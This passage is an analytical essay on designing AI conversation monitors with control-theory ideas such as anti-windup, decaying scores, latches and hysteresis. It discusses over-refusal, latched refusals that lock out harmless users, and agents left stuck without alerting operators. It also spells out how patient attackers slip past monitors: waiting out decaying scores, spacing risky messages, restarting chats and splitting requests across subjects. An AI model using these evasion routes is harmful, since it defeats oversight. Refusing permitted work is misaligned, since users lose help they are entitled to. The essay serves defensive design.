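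Simple anti-windup methods can also work without a stability proof. Sarhadi simulated the steering of REMUS, an autonomous underwater vehicle, with a rudder limited to 20 degrees either side and 30 degrees per second. Without protection against these limits, the controllers became unstable in a demanding series of turns. Two classical controllers, each with one extra feedback gain, followed the commanded heading slightly better than model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the vehicle. Model predictive control moved the rudder less and tolerated a much longer delay (1.45 seconds, against 0.12 and 0.37 for the classical controllers). The vehicle is only marginally stable by itself, because nothing returns it to its old heading after a push, and so it doesn't meet the usual conditions for the modern methods. Sarhadi offers no stability proof for the simple methods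 and cautions that the result may not generalise.

This is mildly encouraging for monitor designers, who also have to work without a proof. But Sarhadi had equations for the vehicle and could use them to simulate it, while a simulation of users has to rely on guesses about their behavior and is only as accurate as those guesses.

### Why the proofs do not transfer

The lack of a user model is the most obvious obstacle, but even with a better model, a chat would still have no setpoint. Åström and Murray explain why controllers use an integral: if the system settles at all, the error must be zero, since otherwise the integral would still be changing. The monitor keeps a sum to collect evidence. Its allowance of 0.2 is not a target, because the assistant doesn't refuse in order to steer the user's turn scores toward it. Even if someone could prove a stability theorem, it would therefore address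 a different problem from the one the monitor's designer is trying to solve.

Anti-windup theory can handle discrete responses if the system under control is well understood. An assistant may have only four responses, from a normal answer to ending the chat, whereas a valve can open by any amount. Some spacecraft thrusters have a similar limitation, because each is either off or at full force and a bank of them gives only a few levels of thrust. *Two-stage anti-windup compensation for systems subject to actuator quantization and saturation* (Turner and Richards, 2024) proves results for such systems, using one compensator for the coarse steps and another for the upper limit. The results guarantee only that the system ends up in a bounded region around its target, because commands below the smallest step produce no force. The main result also assumes a linear model of a machine that is stable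 by itself.

An attacker is harder to deal with than a physical disturbance such as a hill, because an attacker can wait for the monitor's accumulated score, C, to fall, whereas a hill's slope doesn't depend on the controller's integral. Control theory does have worst-case results that cover whole classes of input signals, including hostile ones, but they typically limit how far a machine strays from its intended behavior. An attacker who chats harmlessly until C has fallen causes no such deviation, and the harm comes afterwards from an answer that the monitor allowed.

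Some guarantees carry over because they concern only the arithmetic of the score C. If C is clamped at 1.2, it never exceeds 1.2, whatever anyone types. If the following messages all score 0.1 or less, the user gets a normal answer by the third one. This requires no model of the user, but it does depend on the scorer. If a user's ordinary messages score 0.2 or more, C never falls below the limit again under the clamp, conditional integration or back-calculation. A nurse who asks about drug doses all day could be in that position, and anti-windup would not help.

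### The same turns off both waits

With the clamp, the programmer gets the first normal answer on the second harmless message instead of the 21st, and the attacker needs 4 filler messages instead of 23, so each saves 19 turns. Conditional integration saves each of them 20 turns, and back-calculation saves the programmer 19 and the attacker 18. The monitor receives the same ten scores from both, so a method that only changes the arithmetic can't favor one over the other.

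The loss is smaller than it looks, because the long wait only affected attackers who kept trying while the assistant was refusing. A patient attacker can send two messages scoring 0.7 out of every seven, spaced among harmless ones, and never reach the limit. Clamping, conditional integration and back-calculation do not change that attacker's progress. Someone who is refused can often open a new chat, where a single-session score restarts from zero. Experienced attackers will know this workaround, which the programmer may not. How much real attackers gain by waiting needs to be measured, but the uncapped sum looks like a poor deterrent.

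However, a monitor that clamps its score at 1.2 gives ten attempts the same score as two, and if that score is the only record, nobody can recover the difference later.

### A score for control and a log for evidence

One way to ease the conflict is to keep two records: a bounded score that determines how the assistant responds now, and a complete log that gives reviewers every turn score, the reason for it and the assistant's response. This design is inferred from the arithmetic above, and no one cited here has tested it on a monitor.

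Suppose the programmer and an attacker each send ten messages that score 0.7. Both have a clamped score of 1.2, and both can get a normal answer at their second harmless message. A reviewer could tell them apart by reading the logs. The programmer's log contains ten versions of a question about stopping a process, with the word "kill" recorded as the reason for each score. The attacker's might contain ten rewordings of a request for malware. The reviewer could then correct the scorer's mistake and suspend the attacker's account.

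Anthropic's self-assessment already has something like the second record, since its flags go to human review and don't influence Claude's next answer. The proposal adds a bounded score that runs beside it. The log should count each message once, even if the system scores it several times. It should also mark which messages users sent while the assistant was refusing, because people who think the assistant has misunderstood them tend to rephrase.

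Splitting the records doesn't restore the longer wait within the session. An attacker who needs only one more answer may get it before any reviewer opens the log. A full log also stores more about every user, including those the monitor misjudged, so the operator has to decide how long to keep it and who may read it.

A designer may therefore want the log to affect the chat directly in serious cases, for example by extending a restriction after repeated attempts. The extension needs a limit, because if every logged attempt added two turns, fifty attempts would add 100 and windup would return. A rule that adds five turns after the fifth attempt, and nothing after that, would still treat persistence as evidence while limiting how long the programmer has to wait.

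## Should suspicion fade with time or stay for the whole session?

Anti-windup methods lower a session score sooner, which is an improvement only if the score should fall. Some designers think that a user who has shown clear signs of an attack even once should stay restricted until the session ends, however harmless the later messages look.

### The case for fading

Turn scorers make mistakes, and letting suspicion fade limits how long each mistake affects the session. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for AI agents that gives every entry in its risk record an expiry time, so that elevated risk is temporary. As risk rises, PRISM first adds a warning to the agent's prompt, then blocks high-risk tools, and finally stops the agent from starting sub-agents.

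Some of that risk has nothing to do with the user. When the remote scanner that checks suspicious tool results fails, PRISM adds a limited amount of risk to the session. This is a sensible precaution, since the scanner might have found an attack. But if entries never expired, a harmless user could lose some of the agent's tools for the rest of the session after a few outages.

### How long does an attacker have to wait?

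*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues against letting suspicion fade for autonomous agents that run in loops. Given a single goal, such an agent repeatedly finds work, does it with software tools, checks the result and saves what it learned, with nobody watching. The usual safeguards clear their memory after each round. Wu and colleagues prove that a patient attacker can get past a safeguard even if it carries a decaying risk score from one round to the next.

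Their own defence, LoopHarness, updates its score once per round with FinHarness's rule, the maximum with decay. The new C is the larger of two numbers, the highest attack risk found in the current round and γ times the old C. Certain tasks may run only while C is below a threshold θ. Suppose one round produces evidence of size ρ, which is at least θ, and nothing suspicious follows. After k quiet rounds the score is

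C = γᵏ × ρ

and the restriction lapses at the first k for which this is below θ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

k > log( ρ / θ ) / log( 1 / γ )

The wait is the smallest whole number that satisfies this. It depends on the size of the evidence, the threshold and the decay factor, but not on session length. An attacker who triggers the restriction early in a session of 1,000 rounds waits no longer than one in a session of ten, and then has hundreds of rounds left to use.

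In the paper's example, the initial score ρ is 0.8, the decay factor γ is 0.7 and the threshold θ is 0.5. The ratio of logarithms is 0.470 / 0.357, or about 1.32, so the restriction lapses after two quiet rounds, as the score falls from 0.8 to 0.56 and then to 0.39. Slower decay only delays this, to 10 quiet rounds with γ at 0.95 and 47 with γ at 0.99, and a harmless user mistakenly scored at 0.8 would wait just as long. With γ at 0.7, an initial score below 0.71 drops under the threshold after one quiet round, so the monitor does no better than one with no memory.

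A latch sets γ to 1, so C stays at 0.8 and waiting alone never lifts the restriction.

Nothing in the proof is specific to agents, so it also applies to a chat monitor with this update rule. The sums with an allowance have the same weakness, because an attacker can wait for them to fall too. The algebra doesn't show whether having to wait hinders an attacker enough to matter.

### Three update rules on the same tasks

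Wu and colleagues tested the prediction on 200 task sets built from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of tasks with simulated tools. Each episode had ten rounds. An early risk observation of 0.8 was supposed to block one later task, which the agent reached after one, two or four quiet rounds. Only the update rule differed between runs. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Update rule | 1 quiet round | 2 quiet rounds | 4 quiet rounds |
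|---|---|---|---|
| No carry-over | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Decay, γ = 0.7 | 0.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Latch | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under decay, the average score just before the blocked task was 0.560, 0.392 and 0.193, almost exactly as the formula predicts.

The jump from 0% to 97.0% is less alarming than it looks, because the blocked task was an ordinary benchmark task with no malicious text. An attack counted as successful if the agent completed this task despite the earlier observation. Once the score fell below 0.5, the agent completed it about as often as in harmless episodes (95.5% to 97.5%). The experiment confirms that the software follows the formula, but it is based on the disputed assumption that the restriction should last.

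The harmless episodes in this comparison don't settle the question either. They were copies of the attacks with the risk observation removed, so none of them contained a mistaken flag. Wu and colleagues also ran everything with only one random seed and one assignment of models to roles.

A score that stays high is useful only if something acts on it. When Wu and colleagues kept the latch but removed the component that enforces restrictions, this attack's success rate returned to 97.0%.

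### An agent that can neither finish nor stop

Wu and colleagues separately tested what happens when an attacker's only aim is to trigger the latch. Full task completion was 0.0% with LoopHarness and 100.0% for the same agent with only its per-round safeguards. An episode counts as fully completed only if the system blocks none of its tasks, so 0.0% means that every episode lost at least one task, though the agent may still have completed others.

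LoopHarness also recorded no forced halts in this test, and a forced halt is how it alerts the human operator. Its design may explain this. As C rises, LoopHarness reduces the agent's privileges in steps, down to read-only access, but C alone forces a halt only when it reaches a set limit. Other events, such as confirmed evidence of an attack or tampering with the agent's memory, can also halt the loop. If none occurs, a score latched below the limit can restrict the agent indefinitely, leaving it unable to finish its work without anyone being alerted.

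Wu and colleagues present this as a limit of their design. They call for an explicit, authenticated way to clear the latch only for the matter that triggered it, but the version they tested had none. They also warn that a system that halts and escalates needs staff to respond.

### THRD latches the refusal

LoopHarness latches a score, whereas THRD latches a decision. Ma and colleagues start with the current message's rating, R, which runs from 1 to 5, and add part of a history term, H:

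F = R + ( 1 − (R − 1) / 4 ) × H

H = √( α × h² + β × a² )

Here h is a fixed penalty if an analysis of the conversation has found malicious intent, and 0 otherwise. The term a takes the same penalty if the assistant's previous reply might help someone do harm. The weights α and β set how much each term counts.

The bracket in the first formula equals 1 when R is 1, 0.5 when R is 3, and 0 when R is 5, so history adds most to the scores of messages that look harmless. If the penalty and both weights are 1 and both checks have raised an alarm, H is about 1.41. A message rated 1 then scores 2.41 and gets a cautious answer instead of a normal one. A message rated 3 scores 3.71, which is above the refusal threshold of 3.5, so it is refused instead of getting a cautious answer.

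THRD adds a further penalty when risk rises over three turns. The formula also applies the penalty when the scores stay equal, so three equally harmless messages in a row would trigger it. Whether this changes the response depends on the penalty's size.

F can fall, because it depends on the latest ratings and not on a growing total, but once it exceeds 3.5, THRD refuses every later message without evaluating it. Ma and colleagues reason that later messages are probably part of the same attack, and that evaluating them would only give the attacker more chances to find an evasive wording. They consider missed attacks more serious than mistaken refusals in security-focused settings, but acknowledge that permanent refusal may be too conservative for a general-purpose assistant.

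Ma and colleagues tested THRD against X-Teaming and a second automated attack, Tempest, which explores many possible conversations as branches of a tree. Across both attacks, both models and two sets of harmful requests, 0.2% to 4.0% of attacks succeeded with THRD, compared with 73.0% to 100% without a defence.

The latch accounts for only a small part of the reduction in successful attacks. In the X-Teaming test on Llama, 1.59% of attacks succeeded with the latch and 5.15% without it. Removing either the rating of the current message or the analysis of the conversation raised the success rate to about 25%. The latch might matter more against an attacker who can try for longer, since X-Teaming stops after seven turns.

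Ma and colleagues measured mistaken refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. With THRD, the refusal rate rose from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama, an increase of 2.8 percentage points on each. But XSTest uses single prompts and ends after the first reply, so there are no later messages for the latch to block, and Ma and colleagues note that the latch doesn't affect this measurement. This increase measures how often THRD adds a mistaken refusal on such prompts, but not how much trouble that refusal causes the user in a long conversation.

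### The cost in a long harmless chat

Suppose a monitor wrongly triggers its latch on 1% of harmless turns, and each error is independent of the others. The probability that a harmless 50-turn session has no errors is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. The latch therefore restricts about 39.5% of harmless 50-turn sessions.

The rules differ more clearly in how many messages the user loses. Without any memory, the monitor would wrongly refuse an average of 0.5 messages per session. With decay, using the score of 0.8 and the settings from the LoopHarness example, each error would also lead the monitor to refuse the next message, bringing the average to about 1. With the latch, the average is 10.9, more than a fifth of the session.

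Both assumptions behind the 39.5% figure need checking against real use, starting with session length. Most chats are much shorter than 50 turns. In the public chat logs analyzed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), the median conversation has between one and three exchanges, depending on the product. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports a median of three user messages in a customer-service system and a 95th percentile of ten. But the median in *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a newer collection, is eight turns. The shared Gemini conversations in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* have a median of three exchanges and a mean of 11.2, which implies that a few are very long.

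The error rate can also be far below 1%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of production traffic, against 0.38% for an earlier version. These figures include any correct flags, so the false alarm rates can't be higher. But the classifiers check only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a monitor that covers more subjects would probably make more mistakes.

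The table shows the share of harmless sessions that a latch would restrict if each rate were the chance of a false alarm on each turn.

| False alarms per turn | 3 turns | 10 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.38% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% |

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation, because mistakes cluster by subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier version, reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. If 4% of users faced a false alarm rate of 25% per turn and everyone else faced none, the average would still be 1%, but the latch would restrict only about 4% of harmless 50-turn sessions. Among the affected users, it would restrict 94% of sessions within ten turns. The lower overall figure would hide how rarely some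 users, such as chemists, could finish a session without being restricted.

The harmless sessions that the latch restricts can be weighed against the attacks it stops. Suppose one session in 1,000 is an attack, and the latch reduces attack success by 3.56 percentage points, as in the Llama test. In 100,000 sessions, it would stop three or four attacks. If sessions last 50 turns and the false alarm rate is 1% per turn, it would also restrict about 39,500 harmless sessions. With three-turn sessions and a rate of 0.05%, it would restrict about 150. A latch could be worth having in the second case if the attacks are serious enough, but the first case seems unacceptable for any general assistant.

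### What users lose when they cannot explain

A permanent refusal also prevents the user from clearing up a misunderstanding. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how much clarification can help, using 398 requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose, such as asking how to impersonate a celebrity on social media for a marketing course. For each request, they made a checklist of, on average, 18 pieces of harmless information the user needed. A language model then played the user, following a planned sequence of moves such as explaining the purpose, rephrasing the question or complaining about the refusal.

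Across 14 models, the first reply covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the checklist. Coverage was between 37.0% and 75.2% by the end of conversations in which the user explained the harmless purpose, and between 15.3% and 49.6% when the user only complained, rephrased or made small talk. A monitor that refused everything after the first message would have left these users with only the first reply.

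Harm ratings also rose after the explanations. Zheng and colleagues rated each conversation's most harmful reply from 1 to 5, counting 4 or more as harmful. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the average rose from 1.5 after the first reply to 2.1 with clarifications, while coverage of the checklist rose from 20.2% to 49.9%. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the average rose from 1.5 to 3.9, while coverage rose from 30.6% to 75.2%. Ratings also rose when the user explained nothing, so part of these increases comes from taking the maximum over more replies.

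Every simulated user in this study was honest, but an attacker could also claim to be taking a marketing course. The study therefore shows what honest users lose under a latch, not how many attackers would benefit without one. The difference between the two models suggests that some assistants can take a user's explanation into account without giving up much safety, and a designer with such an assistant has less need for permanent refusal.

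### A latch with a milder response

How much a latch burdens users also depends on what it does once triggered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a latch that switches the user to a less capable Claude model, instead of refusing, when a classifier flags certain requests, such as one for penetration testing. That model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch.

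Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the same thing happens to developers who use the automatic fallback. After one turn triggers it, later turns can go straight to the weaker model. They acknowledge that harmless technical work sometimes sets off the classifiers, which Anthropic tuned to be cautious. A biologist flagged by mistake therefore still gets answers, though weaker ones for a while. When an application runs several agents, only the agent that was refused moves to the weaker model.

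### Latching only on rule violations

LoopHarness combines fading and permanent suspicion. Its latch closes only when a rule detects that someone has broken one of the system's own requirements, for example by altering the agent's saved memory or resubmitting a rejected task without new authorization. Other evidence of an attack raises C, but its effect decays. Wu and colleagues exclude from C both the impact of an action, because an authorized deletion can be drastic without being suspicious, and a checking model's uncertainty.

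A permanent penalty should rest on evidence that is unlikely to be wrong. A database can settle whether anyone issued an approval code, whereas a classifier's score of 0.8 for "manipulative tone" will sometimes be a mistake. But a rule that correctly detects a known scam phrase can still penalize an innocent user, such as a fraud officer who pasted in the scam email. A rule that imposes a permanent penalty therefore needs to check what the user did as well as which words appear.

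LoopHarness doesn't fully separate rules from judgments either. One of its latching flags is "confirmed causal attack", which means that planted text caused the agent's action. The process that sets this flag appears to start with a model's judgment, so a model's mistake could still become permanent.

The compromise also leaves the original loophole open wherever no rule applies. Wu and colleagues point out that evidence without a latching flag still fades after a fixed wait, and that the attacker's main way around the latch is to avoid these flags. In chat, much of the harm that monitors were given memory to catch raises no such flag. The stranger who asks about the councillor's town, running club and training evening forges no approval and alters no record, so under LoopHarness's rule the suspicion would decay as usual.

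Another way to reduce the harm a latch does is to narrow what it restricts. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a system that decides whether an AI agent may carry out each action it requests. In an earlier version, an agent that performed many harmless operations in one area could raise its risk score in an unrelated area and be wrongly denied there. The new version counts repeated behavior separately for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. Repetition within one combination still leads to denial at the same threshold.

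A chat monitor could similarly limit a restriction to one subject. Someone who presents a fake approval code could not request payments for the rest of the session but could still ask about opening hours. A mistaken restriction would last just as long but block much less. But an attacker who splits a harmful project across several subjects would face fewer restrictions.

### From agent loops to chats

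The decay theorem applies unchanged to chat, but the case for a latch is weaker there. LoopHarness's rules can compare records of who authorized a task and where it came from, while most chats provide only the user's own words. An agent's score in LoopHarness also survives a restart, whereas a user can usually clear a session-level latch by starting a new chat, though this means abandoning any work in the current conversation.

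A single mistake also does more harm in some settings than in others. Wu and colleagues designed LoopHarness for agents that can transfer money or delete records, where one wrongly permitted action may be impossible to undo. Most chat answers carry far less risk, but an assistant cannot take back instructions for making a pathogen once someone has read them, so the argument for lasting suspicion applies almost as strongly to chats on that subject. Classifiers for such narrow subjects can also have very low false alarm rates, so that a latch restricts few innocent users. A monitor that watches for every kind of misuse deals mostly with less serious risks and raises more false alarms, so it would do better to let its scores fade while keeping a full log for reviewers.

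## Can a monitor flicker between modes, or lock an ordinary user out?

When a session score fades, it eventually falls back to the threshold that triggered the restriction. Near that threshold, tiny differences between messages can change the mode. Suppose an assistant refuses whenever the session score is 0.5 or more, and over six messages the score is 0.48, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.47 and 0.53. The assistant answers the first message, refuses the second and keeps alternating, so the mode changes five times.

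Small differences between turn scores can produce this pattern. Under the leaky sum, C(now) = γ × C(before) + s, with γ at 0.7, turn scores between about 0.11 and 0.20 would give the last five values. An imperfect scorer could easily vary that much on ordinary messages. The assistant then alternates between helping and refusing an honest user for no visible reason, and it answers half of an attacker's messages.

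### Two thresholds instead of one

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a higher threshold to enter a mode than to leave it. If the assistant enters restricted mode at 0.5 and leaves it only below 0.4, it enters at the second message and stays there. Many household thermostats work the same way. One set to 20 °C might start the furnace at 19.5 °C and stop it at 20.5 °C, so that it doesn't switch on and off every minute.

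Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds a dead band, because score changes within it don't affect the mode. The band has to be wide enough to contain the score's ordinary fluctuation. With the exit at 0.48, the monitor would still release the user at the fifth message (0.47) and restrict them again at the sixth.

Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, which keeps the system in a mode for a set number of turns after entry. With a single threshold at 0.5 and a three-turn minimum in restricted mode, the assistant would refuse messages two to four, answer the fifth and refuse the sixth, changing mode three times. A minimum for normal mode would be dangerous, because the assistant would have to keep answering during those turns however high the score rose.

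Refineries and power stations use both ideas in their alarm systems. If the level in a tank hovers around its limit, the alarm can sound repeatedly, which operators call chattering. To prevent this, engineers add a dead band, or a delay that keeps the alarm active for a while after the reading returns to normal. They may also delay the start of an alarm until the reading has stayed past its limit for a few seconds. Designers of chat monitors should be wary of copying that last delay, because an attacker may need only one harmful answer.

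FinHarness, the monitor for financial agents, has what Jia and colleagues call a dead zone. The agent receives the label "safe" if the session score is 0.1 or less and "uncertain" starting at 0.25, with no label in between. This avoids giving a label on weak evidence, but it doesn't stop flicker, because each boundary is still a single threshold.

The published weights show how a monitor could flicker between modes. A request to override a control scores 0.56 ("unsafe") if it involves both a large sum and a high-risk product, and 0.44 ("uncertain") if it involves only the large sum. If a user alternated between the two requests, the agent's label would change every time. With an exit threshold of 0.4, the label would stay at "unsafe".

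### What the second threshold costs

Hysteresis deliberately makes a monitor path-dependent. At a score of 0.45, the assistant answers a user whose score has risen from 0.3 but refuses one whose score has fallen from 0.6. The difference may partly reflect evidence, since the second user did something that raised the score to 0.5 or more. But the designer chose the band mainly to keep the mode steady, and two users at 0.45 may have similar histories apart from one misread message.

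A designer can widen the band at either end. Raising the entry threshold to 0.55 would leave all six messages in the flicker example unrestricted, but would also delay the response to a real attack. Lowering the exit threshold prolongs every restriction, including those imposed by mistake, and setting it too low makes them permanent.

In the leaky sum with γ at 0.7, a user whose ordinary messages each score 0.1 has a session score, C, that settles at 0.33. If the scorer then wrongly gives one message 0.5, C rises to 0.7 × 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.73 and a restriction starts. If later messages score 0.1 again, C falls to 0.61, 0.53, 0.47, 0.43, 0.401 and 0.38. With the exit at 0.4, the restriction ends after six more turns. It would end after three with the exit at 0.5, and never with the exit at 0.3, because C would settle at 0.33.

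### How a refusal can keep itself going

That calculation assumes that the user doesn't react to being refused. In practice, someone whose harmless question is refused may complain, or may rephrase the question and repeat the word that triggered the refusal. The programmer who asked how to kill a process rephrased the question in this way ten times. If the monitor scores such reactions as extra risk, refusing the user leads to messages that prolong the refusals. Engineers call this positive feedback, in contrast to the negative feedback in a thermostat, which turns the heating off once the room is warm.

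Suppose each message the user sends in restricted mode scores 0.2 more than usual, or 0.3 in total. After the false alarm, C rises from 0.73 to 0.81, 0.87 and 0.91, and settles at 0.3 / (1 − 0.7) = 1.0, so the restriction never ends. Without the false alarm, the same user would have stayed at 0.33 and received normal answers indefinitely.

The condition for release follows from the level at which the score settles. Let b be the ordinary turn score, a the amount that each restricted turn adds, and E the exit threshold. During the restriction, C approaches (b + a) / (1 − γ), so the user gets out only if

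(b + a) / (1 − γ) < E

or, rearranged,

a < (1 − γ) × E − b

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.02, so an added score of 0.02 or more on every restricted turn prevents release. With an added score of 0.019, the restriction ends after 13 turns.

The table shows the effect of lowering the exit threshold, with the entry threshold fixed at 0.5.

| Exit threshold | Turns until release if the user doesn't react | Added score per turn that prevents release |
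|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no hysteresis) | 3 | 0.05 or more |
| 0.45 | 4 | 0.035 or more |
| 0.40 | 6 | 0.02 or more |
| 0.35 | 9 | 0.005 or more |
| 0.30 | never | any, including zero |

Lowering the exit threshold to prevent flicker can lock a user out. A user whose messages score 0.03 higher under restriction leaves restricted mode after five turns with a single threshold at 0.5, but never leaves if the exit threshold is 0.4.

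The model's numbers are invented, and no study cited here has observed such a lockout in a working monitor. The assumption that the user reacts to every refusal is also extreme. Someone who protests three times and then returns to ordinary messages gets out of the lockout after ten turns in total. Still, the model gives a useful design rule: the exit threshold must lie above the level a frustrated but harmless user produces.

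If a is 0.2, that level is 1.0, so no exit threshold below 0.5 can work. The designer could lower γ below 0.25, but the monitor would then lose over three quarters of its score at each turn and could hardly detect a gradual attack. Setting both thresholds above 1.0 would let a single message scoring 0.7 pass unrestricted. A clamp doesn't help either. With C capped at 0.6, a user who keeps protesting stays at 0.6, which is still above the exit threshold.

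Reducing *a* is more promising. The scorer could ignore anger that contains no new request and count a reworded request only once. An attacker who rewords a harmful request would also leave restricted mode sooner, but the assistant would still judge the next request, and the log could still record every attempt.

FinHarness's rules give a score of 0.85 to any message they recognize as coercive or urgent, which might well include an impatient customer's complaints. Since C keeps 70% of its value at each turn, one such message every second turn would keep the label at "unsafe" for as long as the customer kept complaining. The label only advises the agent, so this wouldn't necessarily block anything.

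In FinHarness, Jia and colleagues limit the effect of weaker signs of pressure. A pushy closing instruction contributes only 0.09, or at most 0.30 when combined with a sudden jump to a more powerful type of action. Because FinHarness takes the maximum across the customer's messages instead of adding them up, these two signals alone can never produce the label "unsafe", however often the customer repeats them.

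### What people do after a refusal

The size of the feedback depends on how people react to a refusal, and many leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how refusing a user's first message changed the chance that the user would send another. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared such cases in two public collections of chats instead of running an experiment on users.

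Thirteen combinations of model and chat collection had enough data. In seven of them, a refusal lowered that chance by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. For one of those six, GPT-3.5-turbo on a set of riskier prompts, the estimate was an increase of 8 points, with a margin of error from −6 to +22. Kireyev attributes that estimate to persistent users who retried the refused request.

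People who leave after a refusal can't add to the feedback loop, but they still lose the conversation. Those who stay are likely to be more persistent than average. An operator who examined only long restricted sessions could therefore conclude that most people who are refused keep pushing, and that pushing signals bad intent. *RAW* measures only whether another message arrives, not what it contains, so it can't distinguish a polite rewording from an insult.

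*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives an example of each. One student asked ChatGPT to answer a job interview question in its own voice, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got a useful outline. Another student asked it to compare two pages of a coloring book, which it couldn't see, and the student replied with a one-word insult and left. Neither refusal concerned safety, but a risk scorer could misclassify a message like that insult.

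Refusals can hurt more when the subject is personal. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, including both users and professionals, about refusals during mental health support. One user told an assistant that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. The assistant replied that it couldn't give medical advice, and he felt it was no longer on his side. Other users described anger or shame, and one moved to a competing assistant. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, so it can't show how common these reactions are.

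Tang and colleagues also point out that current designs offer little guidance on what to do when a user pushes back or persists. Their participants wanted the assistant to ask what they meant before refusing. This could interrupt the loop early, because the user's next message would answer a question instead of protesting a refusal. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes a chatbot that does the opposite and repeats the same refusal word for word. The exchange stalls, and the user either escalates or stops.

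A milder restricted mode might also provoke users less. In the user study reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial help. An assistant that answers the safe part of a question could therefore have a smaller value of *a* than one that refuses outright, though the study measured users' feelings, not the risk scores of their later messages.

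Explanations seem to help less when refusals are frequent, which is a problem for restricted mode. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed each of 599 people 18 questions with prepared answers. When two of the answers were refusals, adding a reason raised average satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. The reasons concerned missing or conflicting information, so the results may differ for safety refusals. A specific explanation that told users how to proceed might also work better than these brief ones.

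Some evidence suggests that refusals and complaints are not strongly linked. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compared turns that drew negative feedback with other turns, using the same two kinds of public chat logs as Kireyev, and found nearly the same refusal rate in both groups. But refusals made up only about 2.5% of responses in one collection and under 1% in the other. With about 1,000 turns per group, each group had at most roughly 25 refusals, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

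The same study found that prompts that led to negative feedback were slightly more toxic than others in one collection, with no clear difference in the other. Some dissatisfied users are therefore sending riskier messages, and a scorer that ignored everything people wrote after a refusal would miss them.

### Does one refusal lead to another?

The assistant itself may contribute to a lockout if one refusal makes it more likely to refuse again. This could happen even without an explicit score, because the refusal stays in the transcript that the model reads before its next reply.

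*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 60 questions that each asked for a critical opinion about a type of institution. Some conversations began with the question, while others first made a request on an unrelated topic that the models usually refused. On five models, the earlier refusal significantly reduced the chance of an answer, by at least 11.8 percentage points. On Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, it raised that chance by 16.8 and 10.7 points.

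Jordan also tried opening with a harmless factual question on the same topic, which the models answered. This reduced later compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 24.7% of the questions when they came first but only 0.7% after the harmless opening. An earlier refusal may therefore matter less than having any earlier exchange, so these results don't establish that most models get stuck in a pattern of refusing. Separating these effects would require a harmless opening on an unrelated topic, which Jordan's experiment did not include.

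*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested longer sequences, using 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, written to test for unnecessary refusals. Each model had up to four of its own previous responses as context. The study attributes some of the increase in refusals to small departures from the expected responses, which accumulate as the model's output becomes part of its context. This resembles the feedback in the leaky sum, but the effect varied by model. For three of the four models, full refusal rates were similar to or slightly below those in the study's other test with context.

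These results suggest that lowering C may not restore normal answers. If the old refusals remain in the transcript, some models may keep refusing for a while, and others may become more likely to answer.

### Guardrails built from control theory

Researchers have begun to apply control theory directly to AI safety, using safe sets. A safe set contains the situations from which some sequence of actions can still avoid failure. Suppose a shopping agent must bring a cart under a $50 budget and has a limited number of chances to remove items. An over-budget cart may be inside the safe set with five removals left but outside it with one, so a good guardrail has to intervene while recovery is still possible.

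In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built such a guardrail, called ReGuard. One part estimates how close the agent would come to failure if it took its proposed action and then did everything possible to stay safe. If the estimate is above zero, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a second part replaces the action with a safer one. Both parts learned together from the simulated consequences of their actions.

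In a driving simulation, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it did all the steering. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, did so in 39.5%, and a version of the guardrail with perfect information did so in 85.2%. In the shopping test, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, the same as GPT-4o.

The researchers also tested a monitor that could only stop the agent. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before a crash. The agent succeeded no more often than it did without a guardrail. A chat monitor that refuses everything would also score well on a test that counted only harmful answers.

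In the experiment closest to a conversation, ReGuard played a passenger advising a driver, who was played by another language model. When ReGuard spoke only if it judged the driver's intended action dangerous, safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who listened only to advice that seemed urgent, they rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. These results show that a guardrail can improve safety by advising someone who may ignore it. But the driver was a fixed model with a simple personality, and the experiment gave it no reason to resent the advice or try to trick the guardrail.

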